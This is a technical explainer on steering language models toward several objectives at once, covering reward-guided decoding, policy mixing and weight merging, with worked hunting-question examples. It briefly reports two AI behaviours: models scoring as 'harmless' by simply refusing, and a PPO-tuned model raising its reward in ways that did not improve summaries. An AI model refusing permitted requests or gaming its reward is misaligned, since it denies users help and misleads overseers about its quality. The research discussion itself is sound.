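# Guiding One Frozen Language Model, Mixing Several Aligned Models, or Merging Their Weights

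## What problem do the three routes solve?

Multi-objective alignment adjusts a language model to several goals at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, in proportions that differ from one user to the next. The direct method trains a separate model for each set of proportions, which soon takes too much compute. Researchers have developed three routes that need less. Guidance keeps one base model frozen and uses reward or value models to change its word choices. Policy mixing runs several separately tuned models side by side and combines their predictions. Weight merging averages the parameters of separately tuned models into a single model.

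No single fixed balance between helpfulness and harmlessness suits every application. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked a model which animals one can hunt for fun, and changed only the weights on these two preferences. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks and rabbits, then larger game up to elk, moose and bear. With equal weights, it gave a shorter list and told the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The operator of an outdoor-sports app would want one of the first two replies, while the operator of a service for young children might well prefer the refusal.

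The refusal also shows that "harmless" in these experiments means only a high score from a model that rates harmlessness. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that a model can earn such a score trivially by declining to reply.

### How preference tuning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Adding 1.1 to one token's logit therefore roughly triples its odds against every other token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers use the term policy, written π,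 for a model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token or response.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to move a policy towards what people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. A reward model takes a prompt x and a finished response y and returns one number, r(x,y). It usually learns from people's choices between two responses. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives 95%. With several objectives, there is one reward model for each.

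Most tuning in this field uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has the model generate responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards the high-scoring ones in small, capped steps. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the starting model.

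Both algorithms penalize the policy for moving away from that starting model, called the reference model and written π_ref. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and a smaller β allows more movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from the reference model can get high scores for bad answers. Without the penalty, the policy may also produce only a few high-scoring responses.

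Tuning does not have to change all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each large weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 8, the adapter has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. Many of the tuned models in experiments on all three routes use LoRA adapters.

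### The common target

A user's balance takes the form of a preference vector w, a list of weights that are not negative and sum to one. For k objectives, the target is the policy that maximises

E[w_1 r_1(x,y) + … + w_k r_k(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The solution has a simple form:

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σ w_i r_i(x,y) / β)

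Each response's new probability is proportional to its probability under the base model times a factor that grows exponentially with its weighted reward. Suppose a base model could give only two replies to the hunting question: a direct answer, with probability 0.6, and a refusal, with probability 0.4. The direct answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and the refusal scores −1 and 2. With β = 1, a user who puts 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness gets the direct answer 90% of the time, and a user with the opposite weights gets it 20% of the time. With β = 5, the figures are 68% and 51%. A heavy penalty keeps the probabilities close to the base model's for both users, so the balance each user gets depends on β as well as w.

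This calculation is easy with two possible replies but infeasible with real responses, because the sign ∝ omits a divisor, Z(x), that sums the right-hand side over every response the model could write. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 different responses of 100 tokens. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call the exact calculation nearly impossible for this reason. Z(x) cancels when we compare two finished responses, but writing a response requires something like it. To pick even the first token with the right probability, the model would have to account for the score of every possible continuation, and an ordinary reward model scores only finished text.

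The formula also assumes that what a person wants is a weighted sum of separate scores, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work. For example, someone may want the most helpful answer that meets a fixed minimum level of safety, and that preference isn't a weighted sum.

### Retraining for every balance

Training can approximate π_w without computing Z(x), but only for one w at a time. In multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), developers add up the reward models' scores using the chosen weights and run the usual reinforcement learning on the sum. Zhou and colleagues proposed a version that needs less compute, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). It trains on the preference pairs for one objective, using a DPO-style loss shifted by a margin computed from reward models for the other objectives. In their tests, MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours per model on a safety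 task and 9.4 on long-form question answering, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for MORLHF.

MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum in theory. In practice, MODPO generally did better on helpfulness in the safety task and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, so retraining only approximates that optimum. Researchers use retraining as the standard for judging methods that need less compute, but it isn't guaranteed to give the best possible results.

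The main problem with MORLHF is the number of training runs. A grid with steps of 0.1 contains 11 preference vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four, and each vector needs its own training run and stored model or adapter. Lee and colleagues used 101.94 hours of A100 GPU time for 11 MORLHF runs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Weight merging needs only one model per objective, and training those two models took 18.53 hours. At the same rate per run, 66 vectors for three objectives would take about 610 hours, and three single-objective models about 28. These runs already used LoRA, so training small adapters does not solve the problem. MODPO reduces the compute needed for each run but not the number of runs.

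A coarser grid requires fewer models, but the model nearest to a user's preference may serve that user badly. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that a small change in preference can change the best policy considerably. Testing also becomes harder as the number of objectives grows. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) evaluated their three-objective system at 36 points rather than all 66.

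### Three ways around it

Guidance uses a reward or value model to adjust the base model's next-token probabilities according to w, without changing the base model's parameters. In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) train one small reward model that takes the preference vector as an input, so the same model works for every balance. The guiding model can be much smaller than the model it guides. Lin and colleagues steered a frozen 65-billion-parameter model with a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter one.

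Policy mixing begins with one tuned policy per objective. Each policy receives the same prompt and unfinished response, and the system combines their next-token predictions, weighted by w, before it picks a token. The policies may differ in size, as in one experiment by Shi and colleagues, but they must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

Weight merging also begins with one tuned policy per objective, and then averages their parameters, θ_w = Σ w_i θ_i. The result is one ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the tuned policies. The method needs policies with the same architecture and starting point, and rewards that change smoothly between them. Rame and colleagues treat this smoothness as a working hypothesis to test by experiment.

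A fourth option is to write the balance between objectives into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and train a single model on many preference vectors together, with extra training on those where it currently performs worst. Lee and colleagues did this in 8.95 GPU hours, less than half of what the two single-objective models took. Developers who control the model and know the objectives in advance could use this method, or full retraining, instead of the three routes.

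### Measuring a trade-off

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. Improving one objective from any point on the front makes another worse. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so Rame and colleagues define it relative to a training procedure, and a better procedure can push it outwards. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that earlier work only selects compromises along a fixed front. Its method rewrites training prompts so that each involves several objectives, and raised overall reward by 4.6% on average when the objectives were trained together.

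Two numbers summarise most comparisons. Hypervolume (HV) is the size of the region that a method's outcomes dominate, counted from a fixed reference point. Mean inner product (MIP) multiplies each requested weight by the reward achieved on that objective, adds these products up for each preference vector, and averages the sums over all the vectors tested. Take two imaginary methods, with helpfulness written first in every pair:

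| Requested weights | Rewards, method A | Inner product, A | Rewards, method B | Inner product, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4, 1) | 4 | (1, 4) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 3) | 3 | (3, 3) | 3 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 4) | 4 | (4, 1) | 1 |

Methods A and B reach the same three outcomes, so they have the same hypervolume. The rectangles from (0, 0) to those outcomes cover an area of 11. An extra outcome at (2, 2) would not increase this area, because (3, 3) dominates it. But B gives users with one-sided preferences the opposite of what they asked for, and its MIP is 1.67, compared with 3.67 for A.

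MIP is still an imperfect measure of obedience. A method that ignored the weights and always achieved (4, 4) would have an MIP of 4, better than A, because its rewards are high. Both MIP and HV also depend on the scale of the reward models, and HV depends on the reference point. Lee and colleagues place that point just below the worst scores of all the methods they compare, so adding another method could change every HV value. Rame and colleagues measure the area between the front and an ideal point, for which lower is better. Values from different papers are therefore not comparable, and only the ranking within one experiment is very informative.

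HV and MIP leave out much of what a developer has to consider. Developers also need to compare training time, storage and the computation needed for each token, because a route that takes little computation to train can take a lot to run. Requirements change, so it also matters how easily a route can add an objective. If the developer of the outdoor-sports app later wants funny answers, one system may need only another small model, while another has to repeat its joint training. The last thing to compare is how closely the answers follow the requested balance. A user who moves the weight on harmlessness from 0.5 to 0.6 should get a slightly more careful answer about hunting, not a sudden refusal.

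## How do reward and value models steer a frozen model?

An ordinary reward model scores a finished response, but guidance has to act before each token, when most of the response does not exist yet. The common target π_w shows what ideal guidance would do at that moment. Adding up its probabilities over every response with the same opening gives the probability of the next token:

π_w(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) · E[exp(R(x,y)/β)]

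Here y_t is the next token, y_<t is the text written so far, and R is the weighted sum of the rewards. E averages over all the ways the base model might finish the response after y_t. The base model provides the first factor directly, and guidance methods differ mainly in how they estimate the second.

In the hunting example, a reply that opens with "I can't" may turn into a flat refusal, or it may continue "I can't name one best animal, because seasons differ, but many people start with deer". A good helpfulness score for those first two words would reflect how likely each ending is. A reward model trained only on finished responses has not learned to estimate this likelihood.

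### Scoring fragments and completing them

The simplest method gives the fragment to the ordinary reward model anyway. In ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, the base model proposes its k most likely next tokens. The system appends each one to the text so far, scores the result and computes

score(v) = LM(v) + λ · r(x, y_<t, v)

where LM(v) is the base model's own output for token v, and λ sets how much the reward counts, much as 1/β does in the common target. The system then takes the token with the highest score, or samples among the k tokens with a softmax.

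*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about which replies are more helpful or harmless. With ten candidates per step, average reward was 19.56% higher than with ordinary greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the guided replies as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. GPT-4's ratings are the stronger evidence, because the reward model used to measure the improvement also steered the replies. Raising λ increased average reward only up to a point, after which it fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large λ favours tokens that look good immediately at the expense of the whole reply.

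*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the reward model finished text. For each of ten candidate tokens, a language model that has already been preference-tuned, usually with DPO, writes the rest of the response, and the reward model scores the result. The tuned model is used because the aim is to find out what a token leads to when the later tokens are good, and an untuned model would write mediocre ones. This takes a lot of computation, since completing ten candidates at every step of a 128-token reply means writing about 81,000 tokens.

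In their GPT-4 comparisons, Transfer-Q won or tied against the DPO model in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the dataset. But Transfer-Q draws its candidate tokens from that same DPO model, so the result shows that search can improve a tuned model and is little evidence about steering an untuned one. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, later found a much lower score for Transfer-Q against DPO, 34% when ties count as half. To save computation, they had cut each ending off after 20 tokens, so the reward model was often scoring fragments again. ARGS scored 27% in the same test.

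Multi-objective use is harder because nobody is likely to have a model already tuned for a user's particular w. Chakraborty and colleagues correct for a mismatched model by weighting each ending in proportion to exp((r − r')/β), where r is the reward they want and r' is the one the available model was tuned for. This gives more weight to endings that the available model writes too rarely. In tests with artificially altered rewards, the correction worked better than using the mismatched model uncorrected.

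### Learning the value of an unfinished response

A value model learns to predict the final reward from a prefix (the part of the response written so far), so the system doesn't need to write endings at run time. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the value V of a prefix as the average reward the base model would get by finishing the response itself. For example, if the base model's completions of a prefix would get a reward of 2 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, the prefix has a value of 1.1. At each step, controlled decoding multiplies the base model's probability for a token by exp(λV), where V is the value of the prefix with that token added.

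Mudgal and colleagues compare two ways to train V. The first, which builds on an earlier method called FUDGE, has the base model generate complete responses and trains V to predict the final reward from every prefix. The second, CD-Q, uses the actual reward as the training target at the last token. At every earlier point, the target is the average of V's predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model or a person wrote, but it still needs the base model's probabilities during training.

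The exact formula averages exp(R/β) rather than the reward itself. With β = 1, the opening above gets a value of 1.66 instead of 1.1, because guidance at later steps can still push the reply towards its better ending. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, which penalises movement away from the frozen model one token at a time, is more restrictive than RLHF's.

However, the plain average is useful when there are several objectives, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. A developer can train one value model per objective and add their outputs, weighted by any w, to get exactly the value of the combined reward. Mudgal and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Guidance towards helpful and harmless replies had made the replies longer, so they added a second scorer that penalised length. Without retraining any model, this returned replies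 to their usual length but made them somewhat less helpful and harmless.

Learning V accurately is the harder problem. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, the CD-Q value model gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it. Using these values to guide the model token by token improved helpfulness and harmlessness only slightly. Using them to choose between blocks of text worked much better. In this method, the base model writes several alternative blocks of up to 32 tokens, and the system keeps the one with the highest value. In a simpler test, where the reward was response length, choosing among 6 blocks at a time matched choosing among 50 complete responses.

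Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, independently arrived at nearly the same rule. Their version computes values only for the base model's most likely tokens and gives every other token the average of those values. They argue that V is easier to learn here than in PPO, where the policy keeps changing while the value model is learning. In summarisation tests, GPT-4 preferred their summaries to PPO's about 60% of the time. It rated them about equal to summaries from best-of-128, which generates 128 complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-128 took at least six times as much computation. On conciseness, PPO earned a higher reward, but GPT-4 still preferred the guided summaries, apparently because PPO had learned to raise its reward in ways that did not improve the summaries.

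Value guidance needs the base model's output probabilities but not its parameters, so Han and colleagues could guide GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API and improve its use of software tools. A value model can also work with a different base model, even though it is defined in terms of the original model's completions. Mudgal and colleagues trained one on the smallest PaLM 2 model, and it still worked well with larger PaLM 2 models.

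### A reward model that scores every next token

GenARM removes the separate value model by changing what a reward is. Its autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward for a response is the log-probability that π_r gives it:

r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

A log-probability splits into one term per token, so every token has its own score. Training uses the same preference pairs as an ordinary reward model. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

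L = −E[log σ(β_r Σ_t log π_r(y⁺_t | x, y⁺_<t) − β_r Σ_t log π_r(y⁻_t | x, y⁻_<t))]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β_r is a constant, 0.05 in the main experiment. The loss falls as π_r gives the preferred response more probability relative to the rejected one. It resembles DPO's loss, except that DPO measures each probability against the reference model's. Nobody labels individual tokens, but useful token scores emerge anyway. A model trained on harmlessness data gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in one reply, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in another.

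Xu and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log-probability loses no generality in principle, even though the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one. Any reward r(x,y) becomes a log-probability after subtracting log Σ_z exp r(x,z), where z runs over all responses. That amount depends only on the prompt x, so subtracting it changes neither which response people should prefer nor the target policy.

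For several objectives, GenARM trains one such model per objective and combines them with the base model as follows:

π(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_base(y_t | x, y_<t) · Π_i π_r^(i)(y_t | x, y_<t)^(α_i/β)

The weight α_i corresponds to w_i in the common target. At each step, the base model and all the reward models read the same prompt and unfinished response. Each produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary in a single pass, so they must share a tokenizer. For each token, the system raises each reward model's probability to the power α_i/β and multiplies the results by the base model's probability. It then rescales the products to sum to one, samples a token, adds it to the response and repeats the process.

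Suppose that only three tokens could begin the reply to the hunting question, and that β = 1. The probabilities here are invented:

| First token | Base model | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Result with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Result with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deer" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.759 | 0.386 |
| "Check" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.220 | 0.476 |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.021 | 0.138 |

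A user who cares mostly about helpfulness will probably get a list that starts with deer. If the user instead gives most of the weight to harmlessness, the response will most likely open with advice to check the local rules. Even then, "Sorry" is an unlikely opening. The harmlessness model ranks it first, but the base model and the helpfulness model both give it little probability.

This rule is still an approximation, because the theorem about log-probabilities applies to complete responses, while GenARM rescales the products at every token. The exact probability of a token would include another factor, which is larger when the base model and the reward models give high probability to the same continuations. GenARM leaves this factor out, which lets it choose each token without looking ahead.

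### What the early GenARM tests found

Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with DPO on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, starting both from the same 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's reply in 48% of cases and DPO's in 45%, with ties in the rest. Counting each tie as half a win gives GenARM 51.4%. Sampling error on 300 prompts is nearly three percentage points, so the two methods were roughly even. This was still a large advance for guidance, because ARGS and Transfer-Q did much worse than DPO in the same test.

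GenARM also tests weak-to-strong guidance, in which a small reward model steers a much larger frozen model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model guided Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters that had not yet had preference tuning. The paper compares these guided models with DPO-tuned versions of the same models on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of the gap between the untuned model and the tuned one. It also beat best-of-16 with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model at every size. ARGS often produced gibberish in its longer replies.

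The tests date from 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, so they are better evidence of how these methods rank than of how much guidance would improve a model from late 2026. The 70-billion-parameter result also suggests a limit, since guidance from the small reward model fell almost 30% short of the benefit of tuning.

### One reward model for every balance

With k objectives, GenARM runs k reward models beside the base model at every step. Lin and colleagues add a second complaint: each reward model learns from one objective's data alone, so training never shows how their scores will conflict once a system adds them together. Their alternative, PARM, is a single autoregressive reward model that takes the preference vector as an input. It changes the reward model's weight matrices as follows:

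θ(α) = θ_0 + s · B · W(α) · A

Here θ_0 denotes the original weights and s is a fixed scale. PARM puts a small r × r matrix W between a LoRA adapter's usual matrices, B and A. W has two blocks. One is the same for every user and learns what the objectives have in common, and a linear layer computes the other from α. With two objectives and a 4 × 4 block, the layer turns two numbers into 16, which is far easier than producing the tens of thousands of numbers in B and A.

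Lin and colleagues prove that W makes the adapter more expressive. With B and A fixed, B·W·A can combine r² column-and-row products, while B·A uses only r of them. For any single α, W could be absorbed into B, leaving an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same rank, so PARM's advantage appears only when one B and one A serve users with many different balances. Once α is set, the decoding rule, π_base · π_θ(α)^(1/β), needs only one reward model.

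Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's two blocks get in each other's way. Both extract features from the text, and features that belong to one objective can leak into the shared part or into another objective's part. Their UniARM extracts only shared features, h', and lets the preference vector adjust them:

h̃ = (1 + γ) ⊙ h' + η

The vector γ scales each feature, η shifts it, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. To compute γ and η, UniARM turns a short written description of each objective into a vector, averages these vectors using the weights α, and passes the average through small low-rank matrices. In PARM's adapter, B·W(α)·A, the matrix W depends on α. UniARM also uses a low-rank adapter to extract the shared features, but its W is fixed.

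UniARM also trains on labels that combine the objectives. For a given α, existing reward models score both responses in a pair, and the response with the higher weighted total is labeled as better. The training data therefore includes examples of how a particular weighting resolves a conflict between objectives, as well as separate labels for each objective. Xie and colleagues report that UniARM achieves better trade-offs than PARM. Adapter size cannot explain the difference, because by their formulas the two adapters have the same number of parameters when there are two objectives.

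### Choosing among sampled steps

Other recent designs choose between longer pieces of text instead of single tokens. Longer pieces are easier to score, and Mudgal and colleagues got better results as they lengthened their blocks. CARDS applies an ordinary reward model to short segments of text. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it reached 42% against DPO, compared with 27% for ARGS.

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2026, first released in 2025), Shen, Xia and colleagues use process reward models, which score the steps of a response. The language model writes several versions of the next step, and the system keeps the one with the highest score before continuing. A step is a passage of reasoning in mathematics, a sentence or paragraph in a general answer, or a whole turn in a tutoring conversation.

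How they train a step scorer depends on what they can check. In mathematics, they finish the solution several times from each step and combine a score for the step itself with credit for correct final answers. For a quality such as engagement, a language model they calibrated against human ratings judges the finished versions, and a step counts as good if most of them pass. In tutoring, finishing a conversation would require a real student, so the judge rates the unfinished conversation. For general questions, which have no clear steps, they use ARGS's shortcut of applying an ordinary reward model to partial text.

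Guidance for accuracy raised the share of correct answers in mathematics from 69% to 76%, and to 80% with a scorer that also predicted whether the final answer would be right. In tutoring, guidance for accuracy raised accuracy from 64% to 71% but lowered engagement from 34% to 27%. This drop does not support Shen and colleagues' claim that the objectives they did not target stayed close to their original levels. Each of these runs used one objective's scorer, so a user could switch between objectives but not blend them.

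*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) does blend them. A frozen 3-billion-parameter model drafts seven versions of the next step. Three interchangeable LoRA adapters ("blades") on a frozen 7-billion-parameter model then score each draft for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each score measures how much more likely the draft is with the adapter than without it. The system puts the three sets of scores on a common scale and adds them with weights set by the user. This reverses weak-to-strong guidance, because the larger model only helps score text that the smaller one writes.

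Swiss-Knife pairs the drafts off in a five-round tournament instead of simply keeping the one with the highest total score. Each match produces a probability based on the gap between the two drafts' scores and on how uncertain the adapters are. The system then picks a winner at random, favouring drafts with high ratings and high scores. Karmakar and colleagues prove that a small error in the scores can change these odds only slightly, whereas it can change which draft has the highest score. Random sampling from the raw scores would give similar protection, so the proof supports sampling more than it supports the tournament.

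The paper's experiments give the tournament some direct support. On 125 harmlessness prompts, the average toxicity rating was 0.047 with the tournament and 0.089 with a version in which the higher-scoring draft won each match outright. Shuffling the uncertainty estimates at random among the drafts made no measurable difference, so they carried no useful information about which scores to trust.

### A game between objectives

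Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* against adding the objectives together, because a single total can hide the conflicts between them. Their method, CAGE, still uses an autoregressive reward model for each objective but treats the objectives as players in a game. This type of game comes from economics, where several parties may pay one agent who works for all of them.

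At each step, objective j has a reward q_j for every candidate token and offers the language model a payment y_j for choosing it. The payment must lie between zero and w_j·q_j, so the user's weight caps each objective's influence. This range requires nonnegative rewards, so a developer would have to shift raw log-probabilities, which are never above zero. The language model's token probabilities are then proportional to π_base · exp(Y/τ), where Y is the total payment and τ plays the role of β. Each objective's payoff is the average of w_j·q_j − y_j under those probabilities. The system looks for an equilibrium, in which no objective can increase its payoff by changing only its own payments.

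At the same τ, CAGE can move the base model much less than adding rewards does. For example, suppose there is one objective and two equally likely tokens, with weighted rewards of 4 and 0 and τ = 1. Adding the reward in the usual way raises the better token's probability from 50% to 98%. In the game, the objective would have a payoff of zero if it paid the full 4. Its best payment is about 0.79, which raises the probability to 69%. A fair comparison with GenARM therefore has to match the strength of the two methods first.

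Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium probabilities are unique. They also derive a formula for what the equilibrium maximises. Its main term is still the user's weighted sum of rewards. The other terms are a KL penalty that grows with the number of objectives and a penalty for pushing any token's probability close to zero. On this analysis, the game mainly changes how strongly the system penalises moving away from the base model.

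To find an equilibrium over the candidate tokens, the algorithm solves for each objective's best payment while holding the others fixed, and repeats until the payments settle. Chen and colleagues show that if the payments settle, no objective can gain from a small change to its own payment. They do not show that the payments always settle. The algorithm can stop without finding an equilibrium, so a deployed system would need a fallback rule for tokens where this happens.

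## How are several aligned models mixed token by token?

Policy mixing directly combines the predictions of the tuned policies, so unlike guidance, it needs no reward or value model during generation. The main method is multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024. At each step, MOD raises each policy's next-token probabilities to the power of that policy's weight and multiplies the results.

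### From tuned policies to the mixing rule

The rule follows from the common target. Suppose developers tuned policy π_i for reward r_i, with a KL penalty of strength β towards the reference model. If the tuning worked perfectly, then

π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x,y)/β) / Z_i(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r_i(x,y) = β log(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z_i(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is better. Apart from that constant, a response's reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which tuning multiplied its probability.

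The next step is to put these rewards, weighted by w, back into the common target. The factors of β cancel and the constants disappear into the normalisation, which leaves

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · Π_i (π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(w_i)

The reference model appears once at the front, and again in the denominators to the power w_1 + … + w_k. Because the weights sum to one, it cancels:

π_w(y|x) ∝ Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i)

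This holds in the earlier example, where the base model gives a direct answer 60% of the time and a refusal 40%. With β = 1, perfect tuning for helpfulness alone would raise the probability of the direct answer to 97%, and perfect tuning for harmlessness alone would lower it to 7%. In the helpfulness policy, the log-ratio to the base model is 0.48 for the direct answer and −2.52 for the refusal. These differ by 3, as do the helpfulness scores of 2 and −1. Multiplying the two policies with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the direct answer a probability of 90%, the same as calculating it directly from the rewards.

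The cancellation requires every policy to have the same reference model and the same β, as Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) explain in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*. If developers tuned one policy with half the β of another, its log-ratios would be twice as large for the same reward, and equal weights would count its objective double.

The reference model can also be one of the policies in the mixture. Mixing it equally with a single tuned policy gives the same result as tuning with twice the β. Shi and colleagues point out that an earlier method, DeRa, uses this relation to adjust the strength of tuning after training.

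### Why multiply instead of averaging?

A simpler way to mix policies would be to average their probabilities. Suppose that a helpfulness policy and a harmlessness policy could begin the reply to the hunting question with only three tokens. The probabilities are invented, and both mixtures use equal weights:

| First token | Helpfulness policy | Harmlessness policy | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
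| "Deer" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| "Check" | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

For "Deer" and "Sorry", the product is √(0.70 × 0.02), or about 0.118 each. For "Check", it is 0.28. Dividing each product by the total of all three, 0.517, gives the probabilities in the table.

Averaging is equivalent to choosing a policy at random and letting it pick the token, so the user would usually get the start of a plain list or of a refusal. The product makes "Check" the most likely opening, although neither policy ranks it first. One very small factor makes a product small, so a token gets a high probability only if every policy with substantial weight gives it a reasonable one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in favour of helpfulness, the product gives "Deer" 0.52, "Check" 0.42 and "Sorry" 0.06, while averaging would still give "Sorry" 0.16.

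In practice, a system can add up the policies' logits, weighted by w, and apply softmax to the total. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, because logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant at each step.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, place the product and the average in one family of generalised means. The product is the distribution π that minimises the weighted sum of KL(π ‖ π_i), which penalises π for giving probability to text that any of the policies would almost never write. The average minimises the weighted sum of KL(π_i ‖ π), which penalises π for leaving out text that one of them would write.

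The same paper shows that averaging the models' probabilities for complete answers can never beat the best model in expected accuracy, because the result is a weighted average of the models' accuracies. Multiplying the probabilities can do better than the best model if the models tend to share their right answers and differ in their wrong ones. Chan and colleagues tested pairs of models, and pairs of prompts for one model, on database queries, arithmetic, word sorting, multiple-choice questions and structured documents. Products and other consensus rules consistently beat probability averaging. Combining also usually beat the better member of the pair, except on the multiple-choice questions. However, both members of each pair were meant to produce the same correct answer, which is easier than reconciling helpfulness with harmlessness.

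### Other penalties and the barrier condition

KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each has a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and the penalty is β times the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses. Ordinary KL uses f(u) = u log u. For a suitable f, Shi and colleagues recover each reward from the derivative f′ and arrive at a more general rule:

choose y to maximise π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹(Σ_i w_i f′(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))

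Here (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of f′. For ordinary KL, f′ is a logarithm plus one, and the rule reduces to the product. Forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, gives a weighted harmonic mean, 1/Σ(w_i/π_i). This penalizes a token more than the product does when any one model finds it unlikely, and it would give "Check" 78% in the table above. The reference model cancels here too, but it remains in the formula for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL. For that case, Shi and colleagues' code uses the ordinary product to avoid numerical problems.

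With penalties other than ordinary KL, the general rule leaves out a normalising constant that affects the probabilities. A theorem in the paper partly justifies this by showing that the rule never selects a response when another has a higher probability under the reference model and at least as high a weighted reward. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the trade-off between reward and penalty that the user wanted.

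A penalty works only if f is a barrier function, meaning that f′ has no finite value at zero, as with log u, which falls without limit as u approaches zero. Reducing a response's probability to zero is then never worthwhile, so the ratio of that probability to the reference model's still reflects the response's reward. Total variation and chi-squared divergence lack this property, so tuning under either can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, and the ratio then no longer reflects how low the reward was.

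The extreme case is tuning with no penalty. Take four possible responses and two rewards:

- Response 1 scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second.
- Response 2 scores −1 on the first reward and 1 on the second.
- One of responses 3 and 4 scores 0.5 on both rewards, and the other scores 0 on both.

The first tuned policy always writes response 1, and the second always writes response 2. A user with equal weights should get the response that scores 0.5 on both objectives, but nothing in the two policies shows whether that is response 3 or response 4. Shi and colleagues prove that without a barrier function, any method that uses only the tuned policies and the reference model can fail in this way by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof covers both mixing and weight merging. The KL penalty therefore preserves the information needed for mixing, in addition to keeping a policy close to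 the reference model.

### Choosing one token at a time

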